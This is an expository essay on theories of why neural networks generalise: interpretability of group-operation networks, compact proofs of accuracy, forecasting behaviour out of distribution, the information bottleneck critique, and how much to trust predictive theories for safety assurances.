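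Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had found part of the same structure. The structure is easiest to picture with four objects, where each shuffle turns or reflects a tetrahedron so that its corners change places. A hidden unit measures the final position of one corner along some fixed direction. This measurement comes from a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues said, and it depends only on where that corner goes, so it is the same for every shuffle in a coset, as Stander and colleagues said. With five objects, the figure has five corners and needs four dimensions.

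This account also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one representation much more often than another, although both used matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that the smallest suitable figure has 5 corners for the common representation and 10 for the rarer one. A complete circuit needs a hidden unit for every ordered pair of corners, including each corner paired with itself, so it takes at least 25 units for the common representation and 100 for the rarer one.

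Wu and colleagues then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their success was only weak evidence for it. Both original teams had intervened successfully, but neither had found the complete mechanism.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argues that approximate cosets connect the circuits for shuffles with those for modular addition. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies how training leads networks to irreducible representations. Which representations a network learns varies with the random seed, and *Math for AI safety* poses the problem of calculating their probabilities from the network's width and the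 strength of weight decay.

### Grading an explanation with a proof

If we understand how a network works, we should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used this idea to measure understanding. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

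The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input is 13, 12, 10 and 5, about 76 per cent of the attention goes to 13, 22 per cent to 12 and 2 per cent to 10, so 13 gets the highest score. Gross and colleagues used different amounts of this understanding to construct 102 kinds of proof, each of which gives a lower limit on a network's accuracy. The table shows four of them.

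| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The paths, and the way attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without allowing for how little some components vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is four million times shorter than the first because it only has to show that the network is right on sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this design is then right on all other sequences too. The third and fourth proofs are shorter still, but they give weaker guarantees because they have to assume the worst about whatever they leave out when simplifying the network. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was generally stronger for networks whose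 attention was closer to the idealised description.

Worst-case assumptions become a serious problem when several simplifications combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the actual errors stayed small, but the largest errors they could not rule out were orders of magnitude bigger, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to build up. If so, a short proof about a deep network may be impossible even when we understand its main algorithm.

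Wu and colleagues used the same method to judge the accounts of the shuffling networks. Their program builds an idealised network that follows an account exactly, then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. With their own account, it took 0.75 seconds per network on average, versus 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and nothing for about half. With the coset account, it guaranteed nothing for any network.

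Many of the networks without a guarantee did not follow Wu and colleagues' account. They had all passed the earlier tests, because every network used both irreducible representations and cosets, so the failed proofs revealed a gap that other methods had missed. But a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because its writer may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have done so with the coset account. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs because they test whether an explanation is both accurate and simple.

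These experiments show more about how to grade explanations than about how to predict accuracy. In both tasks, trying every input gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. A short proof would be more useful for a network with too many inputs to try, but it would need a precise description of those inputs, which is easy to give for lists of four numbers but which nobody can yet give for photographs. Generalisation bounds need only a random sample of inputs.

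### Forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether looking inside a network helps to predict what it will do when the data change. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, while every invalid string broke both rules, so both rules fitted the data equally well. They then tested the networks on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is not correctly nested.

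All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind, but their answers differed on unfamiliar ones. Many counted brackets and accepted almost all of these strings, while others checked the nesting and rejected most of them. A small third group judged the strings by the first bracket alone. These networks could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule came from a circuit the networks had learned early in training and later suppressed on familiar data. If so, a circuit with no visible effect in ordinary tests can control what a network does on unfamiliar data.

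Li and colleagues looked at a network's attention only on familiar strings to forecast which rule it would follow. In some networks, certain attention heads (the units that select which parts of the input to use) picked out the positions where the string up to that point contained more closing brackets than opening ones. Networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. The attention patterns made the forecast better than one based on the training settings alone.

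When Li and colleagues disabled these heads, which appear to carry out the nesting rule, they found that some kinds had been suppressing it. In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn statements into questions. Given "The dog that can bark has slept", a model should produce "Has the dog that can bark slept?", but one that moves the first auxiliary verb will start with "Can". A similar attention pattern predicted which rule a model would follow, but removing it did not change the model's behaviour on unfamiliar sentences.

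Like a barometer reading, these attention patterns help predict an outcome without explaining it. Li and colleagues accept this and describe their aim as instrumentalist, meaning that they want a theory to predict and do not require it to describe real mechanisms. Their result complicates the claim that researchers who can inspect a network's internals have no excuse for leaving the mechanism unexplained, because they used full access to make a better prediction and still did not explain the mechanism.

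However, Li and colleagues could check this pattern against hundreds of similar networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings they knew. Nobody has hundreds of separately trained copies of the largest language models to check such a pattern against. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which features that caused a network's answers on familiar data predicted its errors under simulated shifts in the data better than features that did not. Knowing the mechanism may therefore improve a forecast, even if a useful forecast is possible without it.

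Predictions can also help choose between mechanisms. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) considers a translation system that may choose gendered words by responding to gender directly or by using a person's profession as a substitute. Both explanations can be reproduced, so only their different predictions for unfamiliar data can show which one should guide a repair. The teams that studied shuffles could not use this test because their networks had only 14,400 possible inputs, and both accounts of how those networks worked implied the right answer for every input.

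### The source of the data

Engineers can inspect every weight and training example without knowing the process that produced the examples. In the six-weight model, we know every weight, but the test error still depends on whether the shared feature keeps its relation to the answer in new data. Simon and colleagues list the data as one of four components of a deep learning system, along with the architecture, the task and the learning rule, and they say that the processes that produce data have resisted simple description.

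Their paper led to a dispute in 2026 over whether the missing theory is a theory of data. One side argued that theories of training have become sophisticated but still explain little about the largest language models, so the important complexity is probably in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but we have no principled way to calculate that similarity if we can only measure the loss on each task.

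This side also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show, in the simplest case, that all learners do equally well on unseen inputs when we average over every possible way of labelling them. If a learner calls a new photograph a cat, it is right under half of the possible cat-or-dog labellings. A learner can do better than chance only if the data have some structure that suits it.

Critics replied that the theorems apply just as much to the learner. A rock will not generalise from any data, so a network's success must also reflect its inductive bias. They added that the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalisation has to refer to the data, so the recent disappointments add little. If theories of training have been of little practical use, that is no reason to expect a theory of data to be more useful, and there may be no compact explanation to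 find in either training or data.

The critics seem right that a theory of data is not enough by itself. Given the same four examples, gradient descent generalises much better than guess and check in the six-weight model. The more successful predictions, such as the kernel formula and Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents, also use properties of both the data and the learner.

But the other side is right that researchers cannot learn anything certain about data a network has not yet processed by inspecting the network, even if they have the resources to record more of its training. They can avoid this difficulty by generating the data themselves, as Li and colleagues did with brackets. They then have to study real text or photographs to show that these share the structure that mattered in the artificial data.

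## When a predictive theory should be accepted

Engineers have to decide how far to rely on theories of generalisation whose mechanisms nobody has confirmed. Some researchers ask for accurate predictions now and a derivation later. Others want to know what a particular network has learned before they trust it. They disagree partly because they have different uses in mind, and a wrong mechanism does little harm in some uses but a great deal in others.

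### The alchemy exchange

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He was accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an earlier paper with Ben Recht on random features. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he was objecting to researchers accumulating tricks that worked well in practice but that they understood very poorly.

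Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He pointed out that people had built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought the attitude was dangerous. He said researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, even though they worked, because training was not guaranteed to succeed, and had favoured methods they could prove things about.

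In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important because they fix immediate problems. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems about small building blocks, so that newcomers could learn what experienced engineers knew only by intuition. He did not think the field lacked mathematics.

LeCun's examples are a good defence of using a method before anyone can explain it, but a weaker defence of leaving it unexplained. Engineers could not have established Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines by building more engines. Nearly a decade after LeCun gave his examples, Simon and colleagues still describe the training of large models as more alchemy than science.

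### Seven requirements for a theory of training

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics, their proposed theory of training, to predict the average behaviour of networks accurately. They care less about proving what happens in the worst case. Their paper lists seven requirements for the theory, some about prediction and others about explanation.

| Requirement | What the theory should do | Mainly concerns |
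|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Start from the rules of training, and eventually derive any interim assumptions | Explanation |
| Mathematical | Make unambiguous quantitative statements | Prediction |
| Predictive | Make claims that simple, repeatable measurements support | Prediction |
| Comprehensive | Cover training, internal representations and final weights in one picture | Explanation |
| Intuitive | Give simple insight that removes the mystery | Explanation |
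| Useful | Reduce trial and error, guide the design of datasets, support safety work | Prediction |
| Humble | State where it stops working | Both |

A theory could meet the requirements about prediction long before it met the others. Scaling laws, for example, are quantitative and useful, but nobody has derived them from the rules of training. The requirement that a theory be fundamental is therefore what separates this programme from van Fraassen's account of acceptance. Simon and colleagues will work with an unexplained assumption, but they think it still needs to be explained.

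Simon and colleagues' best practical example concerns the learning rate. With standard settings, the best learning rate for a transformer falls as the network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale each layer's starting weights and learning rate with width so that the network keeps learning features at any width. The best learning rate then stays nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. The derivation applies to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues admit that it does not fully account for how well the method works at the widths people use.

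Another result comes closer to a mechanics in the ordinary sense. In 2025 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues studied gradient descent that uses every training example at each step. On realistic networks, its whole path closely followed that of a simpler process, in which the weights move smoothly down the loss but are penalised for entering regions where it curves sharply. The learning rate acts through this penalty. Simon and colleagues say the remaining task is to find out how such changes in the path affect what the network learns, and why lower curvature sometimes improves generalisation.

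Critics replied in 2026 that theorists have mostly used such results to recover facts that experimenters already knew. They accept the method for transferring learning rates as an exception, but say researchers can also arrive at it by trial and error or from a simple model of a few linear layers. They think the case that some theory of training will emerge is stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. One critic adds that very simple models of superposition have done more for practice than the rest of the theory, because they led to tools, used by at least one leading AI company, for separating a network's features.

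The critics also object that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm inside any particular network, so nobody could use it to audit one. Simon and colleagues largely accept this, and note that engineers train networks to tell dogs from cats because nobody can write down a formula for doing it. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. Identifying the algorithm is a task for mechanistic interpretability in this comparison. They expect learning mechanics to help by testing that field's assumptions, for example that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity, or that researchers can trace a behaviour to a small part of the network.

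This answer is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide today whether to trust a particular network. The complaint about recovering known facts is harder to judge, because philosophers disagree about whether explaining a known fact supports a theory less than predicting a new one does.

### Predictions made before and after the data

Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that we should judge a series of theories, which he called a research programme, by how it changes over time. A programme is progressive if its successive versions lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit results they already have. In these terms, the critics claim that learning mechanics is not yet progressive.

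John Worrall argued that a result's support for a theory depends on how scientists used the result, not on when they obtained it. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for over fifty years when Einstein explained it. But Einstein did not adjust any constant in his theory to fit Mercury, so on Worrall's view the old result supports general relativity as strongly as a new one would. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the floor of 1.69 in their formula to fit the losses, so it gives the formula no such support.

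Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) argued that prediction is valuable because of the danger of overfitting. Suppose someone takes ten measurements of a quantity that really follows a straight line, with random errors of variance 1. A fitted line has two adjustable constants, and a polynomial of degree seven has eight. On average, the line's squared error on these measurements is 0.8 and the polynomial's is 0.2. If we repeat the measurements at the same ten points, the line's average squared error is 1.2 and the polynomial's is 1.8, so the polynomial predicts the new data worse even though it fitted the old data better.

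A theorist who builds a theory around known results can overfit them, just as a network can overfit its training data. A novel prediction checks for this in the way a test set does. Hitchcock and Sober point out that when we can see both the data and the number of adjustable constants, we can correct for overfitting directly, for example by penalising each constant. We then learn nothing more from knowing which results came before the theory. Novel predictions matter when we cannot see how much the theorist adjusted the theory.

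Readers of deep learning papers often can't see how many measures were tried before one was reported. Suppose researchers try 40 worthless complexity measures on six pairs of networks, and each measure has an independent 50 per cent chance of ranking each pair correctly. The chance that at least one measure ranks all six pairs correctly is about 47 per cent. A reader who sees only that measure, presented with a theory, will overestimate the evidence for the theory. Double descent showed that the number of parameters is a poor guide to overfitting in large networks, so we should not expect a simple correction, such as counting a theory's constants, to work for every theory about them.

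Others reply that a result supports a theory equally well whether scientists obtained it before or after they proposed the theory. John Maynard Keynes took this view in 1921 and called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. If a theory gives a result a 90 per cent chance and its rivals give it 10 per cent, the result multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by nine, regardless of when it was measured.

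However, the probability a theory assigns to a result depends on how many other results it could have fitted. The manifold account of scaling implies an exponent of 4/d. If d was equally likely to be any whole number from 4 to 100, the account assigned a probability of about 1 per cent to the exponent for d = 12, even though it fits that exponent perfectly once someone has chosen 12. Cagnetta and colleagues measured their two constants from text and from models' dependence on context, so their theory could be adjusted much less. The reply therefore keeps most of Worrall's distinction and drops only the emphasis on time. It does not remove the problem of hidden attempts, since nobody can calculate a probability from unreported trials.

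The case for accepting learning mechanics is stronger than its critics suggest, but incomplete. The formula for kernel regression yields double descent without any constant chosen to produce the peak, so it deserves credit even though experimenters had already seen the peak. But theorists still choose which simplified model to study and which known facts to compare it with. Making predictions before the experiments are run would guard against favourable choices, and Simon and colleagues call forecasting scaling exponents from first principles a decisive test for theories of scaling.

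### A mechanism that did not survive testing

Waiting for a mechanism may not avoid these difficulties, because a proposed mechanism can be appealing, come with striking measurements, and still be wrong. The information bottleneck is the best-known example in this field.

The idea is that a good representation of an input keeps what is relevant to the answer and discards the rest. Mutual information makes this precise by measuring, in bits, how much one quantity tells us about another. If X is the input, T the activity of a layer and Y the correct answer, the best representations make

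I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

as small as possible, where β sets how much the answer matters compared with compression. Plotting a layer's two values against each other at every stage of training gives a path in what researchers call the information plane.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, followed such paths in a small network. Its input was 12 binary digits representing points on a sphere, and its yes-or-no answer had to stay the same when the sphere was rotated. Identifying one of the 4,096 possible inputs takes 12 bits. The inputs fall into 64 groups whose members differ only by rotation, so a layer that kept only the group would need at most 6 bits, and the answer needs about 1.

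Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. In a short early phase, the layers gained information about the answer. In a much longer one, after the training error had become small, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which makes the weights drift randomly once the average gradient is small. They believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. They also inferred that many different settings of the weights would do equally well, so interpreting a single unit was practically meaningless.

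Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested each link in this account, beginning with the measurement. When a layer's exact activity differs for every input, as it usually does, it always identifies the input completely, so no compression can appear. To get a value that changes, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. The plotted quantity was therefore information about the binned activity, not the activity itself, an observation that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also cites from Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues.

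To see why this matters, suppose a single unit receives the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, multiplies each by a weight and applies tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. The table gives the information, in bits, that the unit's binned output carries about its input, and the same quantity for a rectifier whose output is sorted into bins of the same width.

| Weight | tanh unit | Rectifier |
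|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 |

With a weight of 5, the tanh outputs for 1 and 2 are both above 0.999 and fall in the same bin. The information therefore seems to drop from 2 bits to 1 as the weight grows, although the four exact outputs still differ. A rectifier does not level off for positive inputs, so its estimated information never drops. Weights usually grow during training, and this growth alone can produce a compression phase in a tanh network.

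Saxe and colleagues replaced the tanh units in the original network with rectifiers, and the compression disappeared from those layers while the network still generalised well. They found the same difference between the two kinds of unit on handwritten digits, using a different estimate of information. They also trained tanh networks on all the examples at every step, which removes the randomness from the updates, and the layers still compressed.

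Compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Deep linear networks could generalise well or badly without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data compressed substantially but still overfitted. Saxe and colleagues did find limited compression in a task with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs. Information about the irrelevant inputs eventually fell, but this happened while the network was learning the relevant ones, not in a later phase, and total information about the input did not fall.

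Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby did not accept these results. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports that they disputed the critics' estimates of information during the public review of the critics' paper. Its own estimates again show two phases. The 2018 version of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's paper, reprinted in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), keeps the two phases, and Tishby's 2018 tutorial slides still present the layers as converging to the theoretical optimum.

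Better estimates could show that more networks compress than Saxe and colleagues thought, but they would not restore the causal claim, which requires compression to affect generalisation. For linear networks, Saxe and colleagues calculated the information exactly, after assuming a fixed amount of noise, so those results do not depend on estimates. They also describe linear networks that compute the same function but differ in the information. Dinh and colleagues had raised the same objection to sharpness, which can also differ between networks that compute the same function.

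Räz classifies the bottleneck account as an attempt to explain the function a network computes by its structure and training method. In an earlier article, *Understanding deep learning with statistical relevance* (2022), he connects it with Wesley Salmon's theory of explanation. For Salmon, we explain an outcome by placing the case in a class where no further division changes the outcome's probability. The 64 groups of patterns are such classes, because once we know a pattern's group, we learn nothing more about the answer from knowing which member it is. Räz proves that Salmon's classes are the same as minimal sufficient statistics, which the bottleneck generalises.

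Räz calls the resulting explanation sub-causal, so it does not require a compression phase or random wandering of the weights. It still requires trained networks to represent inputs in roughly this way, which the binned measurements could not establish. Simon and colleagues also think some account of learning as compression will probably hold, and say the open question is how training produces the compression. They group the information bottleneck with the compression bounds of Lotfi and of Finzi, but those bounds concern how short a description of the weights can be, so Saxe and colleagues' experiments are not evidence against them.

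The choice of measure can mislead in current work too. Different networks seem to represent their inputs more similarly as they improve, and Simon and colleagues take this as a sign that a simple theory is possible. They also cite a 2026 study which found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

### More than one explanation

People who put mechanisms first can answer that the bottleneck was a poorly tested mechanism, and that testing exposed its flaws. A forecast based on earlier networks relies on the next one working in the same way, whereas someone who knows the mechanism can look for it in the new network. This argument is strong where researchers have identified a mechanism as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. But researchers have done this for very few behaviours of large models, and requiring it everywhere would mean giving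 up forecasts that work.

Räz argues that explanations differ in what they explain and what they use to explain it, so there is no single kind to wait for. A bank customer who asks why a model refused a loan may want to know which change to the application would have reversed the decision. Someone else may want to know why the bank used that model at all, which the answer to the customer's question would not explain. Asking why networks generalise can also mean asking why they do not overfit, or why they do well on some data and badly on other data. Räz thinks the second question deserves more attention because it could reveal which features of the data good generalisation depends on.

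Some answers are still unacceptable under this pluralism. Räz hopes for a limited set of reasonable questions, each with a limited set of acceptable answers, although nobody has yet listed either. An explanation must be grounded in fact and simple enough for people to understand. These demands conflict, because a complete record of a network's training would be accurate but impossible to understand. Räz therefore allows idealisations as long as their authors label them, but warns that later writers often omit the labels. For example, kernel theory is a good explanation of learning in a network with a fixed kernel, but it is misleading when repeated as an account of language models.

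### What a wrong mechanism would cost

When an engineer uses a theory to choose a training run, a wrong mechanism does little harm as long as the forecast is right. Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on model size produced a better model, although they were probably wrong about why Kaplan and colleagues had advised differently. A failed forecast can waste a great deal of computing time, but engineers can watch the loss during training and stop early. They can also do a series of smaller runs first. The mechanism matters more when they extrapolate far beyond those runs, since knowing it may be the only way to tell that the trend is about to change.

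A measure that merely correlates with test error can be good enough for ranking finished models. If it is wrong, someone picks the worse network, and a labelled test set will usually reveal the mistake. Correlation is not enough if engineers start training networks to improve the measure. For example, someone who believed the bottleneck account might try to make layers compress more, and could succeed by using tanh units with large weights. The measured information would fall, but there would be no reason for the network to generalise better.

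Relying on a network after the data change is riskier, because someone with a wrong account of what it has learned will trust it in the wrong cases. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems. About a third of one system's images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the other's, and a network could identify almost perfectly which system an image came from. A pneumonia network could therefore do well partly by recognising the hospital system, and performance dropped on images from a third system. Someone who thought the network relied only on signs of disease would have expected it to work there too.

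Räz calls this being accurate for the wrong reasons, and suggests that an explanation of generalisation might show in which contexts networks rely on such features. Tests on data from the original source cannot reveal the problem, and labels for the new source may arrive only after doctors have used the predictions. An engineer can still accept a forecast that lacks a mechanism, such as one based on agreement between networks, if there is a check that works without labels and the shift resembles ones on which the method has succeeded. Even a correct mechanism is not enough if the feature it uses changes meaning in the new data, as in the six-weight model.

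A safety assurance is a claim that a system will not do something harmful, even in rare cases, so average accuracy is weak evidence for it. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. At a million requests a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the requests resemble the tests, which is false if someone is searching for inputs that cause harm. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* compares machine learning with cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a theory. A cleverer attacker may still break a cipher that nobody has broken so far.

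Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will provide rigorous foundations for safety work, but a theory of average behaviour cannot support an assurance that a particular network is safe without further evidence about that network. Evidence of a mechanism can also be insufficient, as it was for the shuffling networks, and a network may keep a suppressed rule, as some of those trained on brackets seem to have done. Anyone who bases an assurance on a mechanism therefore has to show that no other part of the network can take over. A mistaken assurance can lead to the harm it was meant to rule out, and a failure may be the first sign of the mistake.
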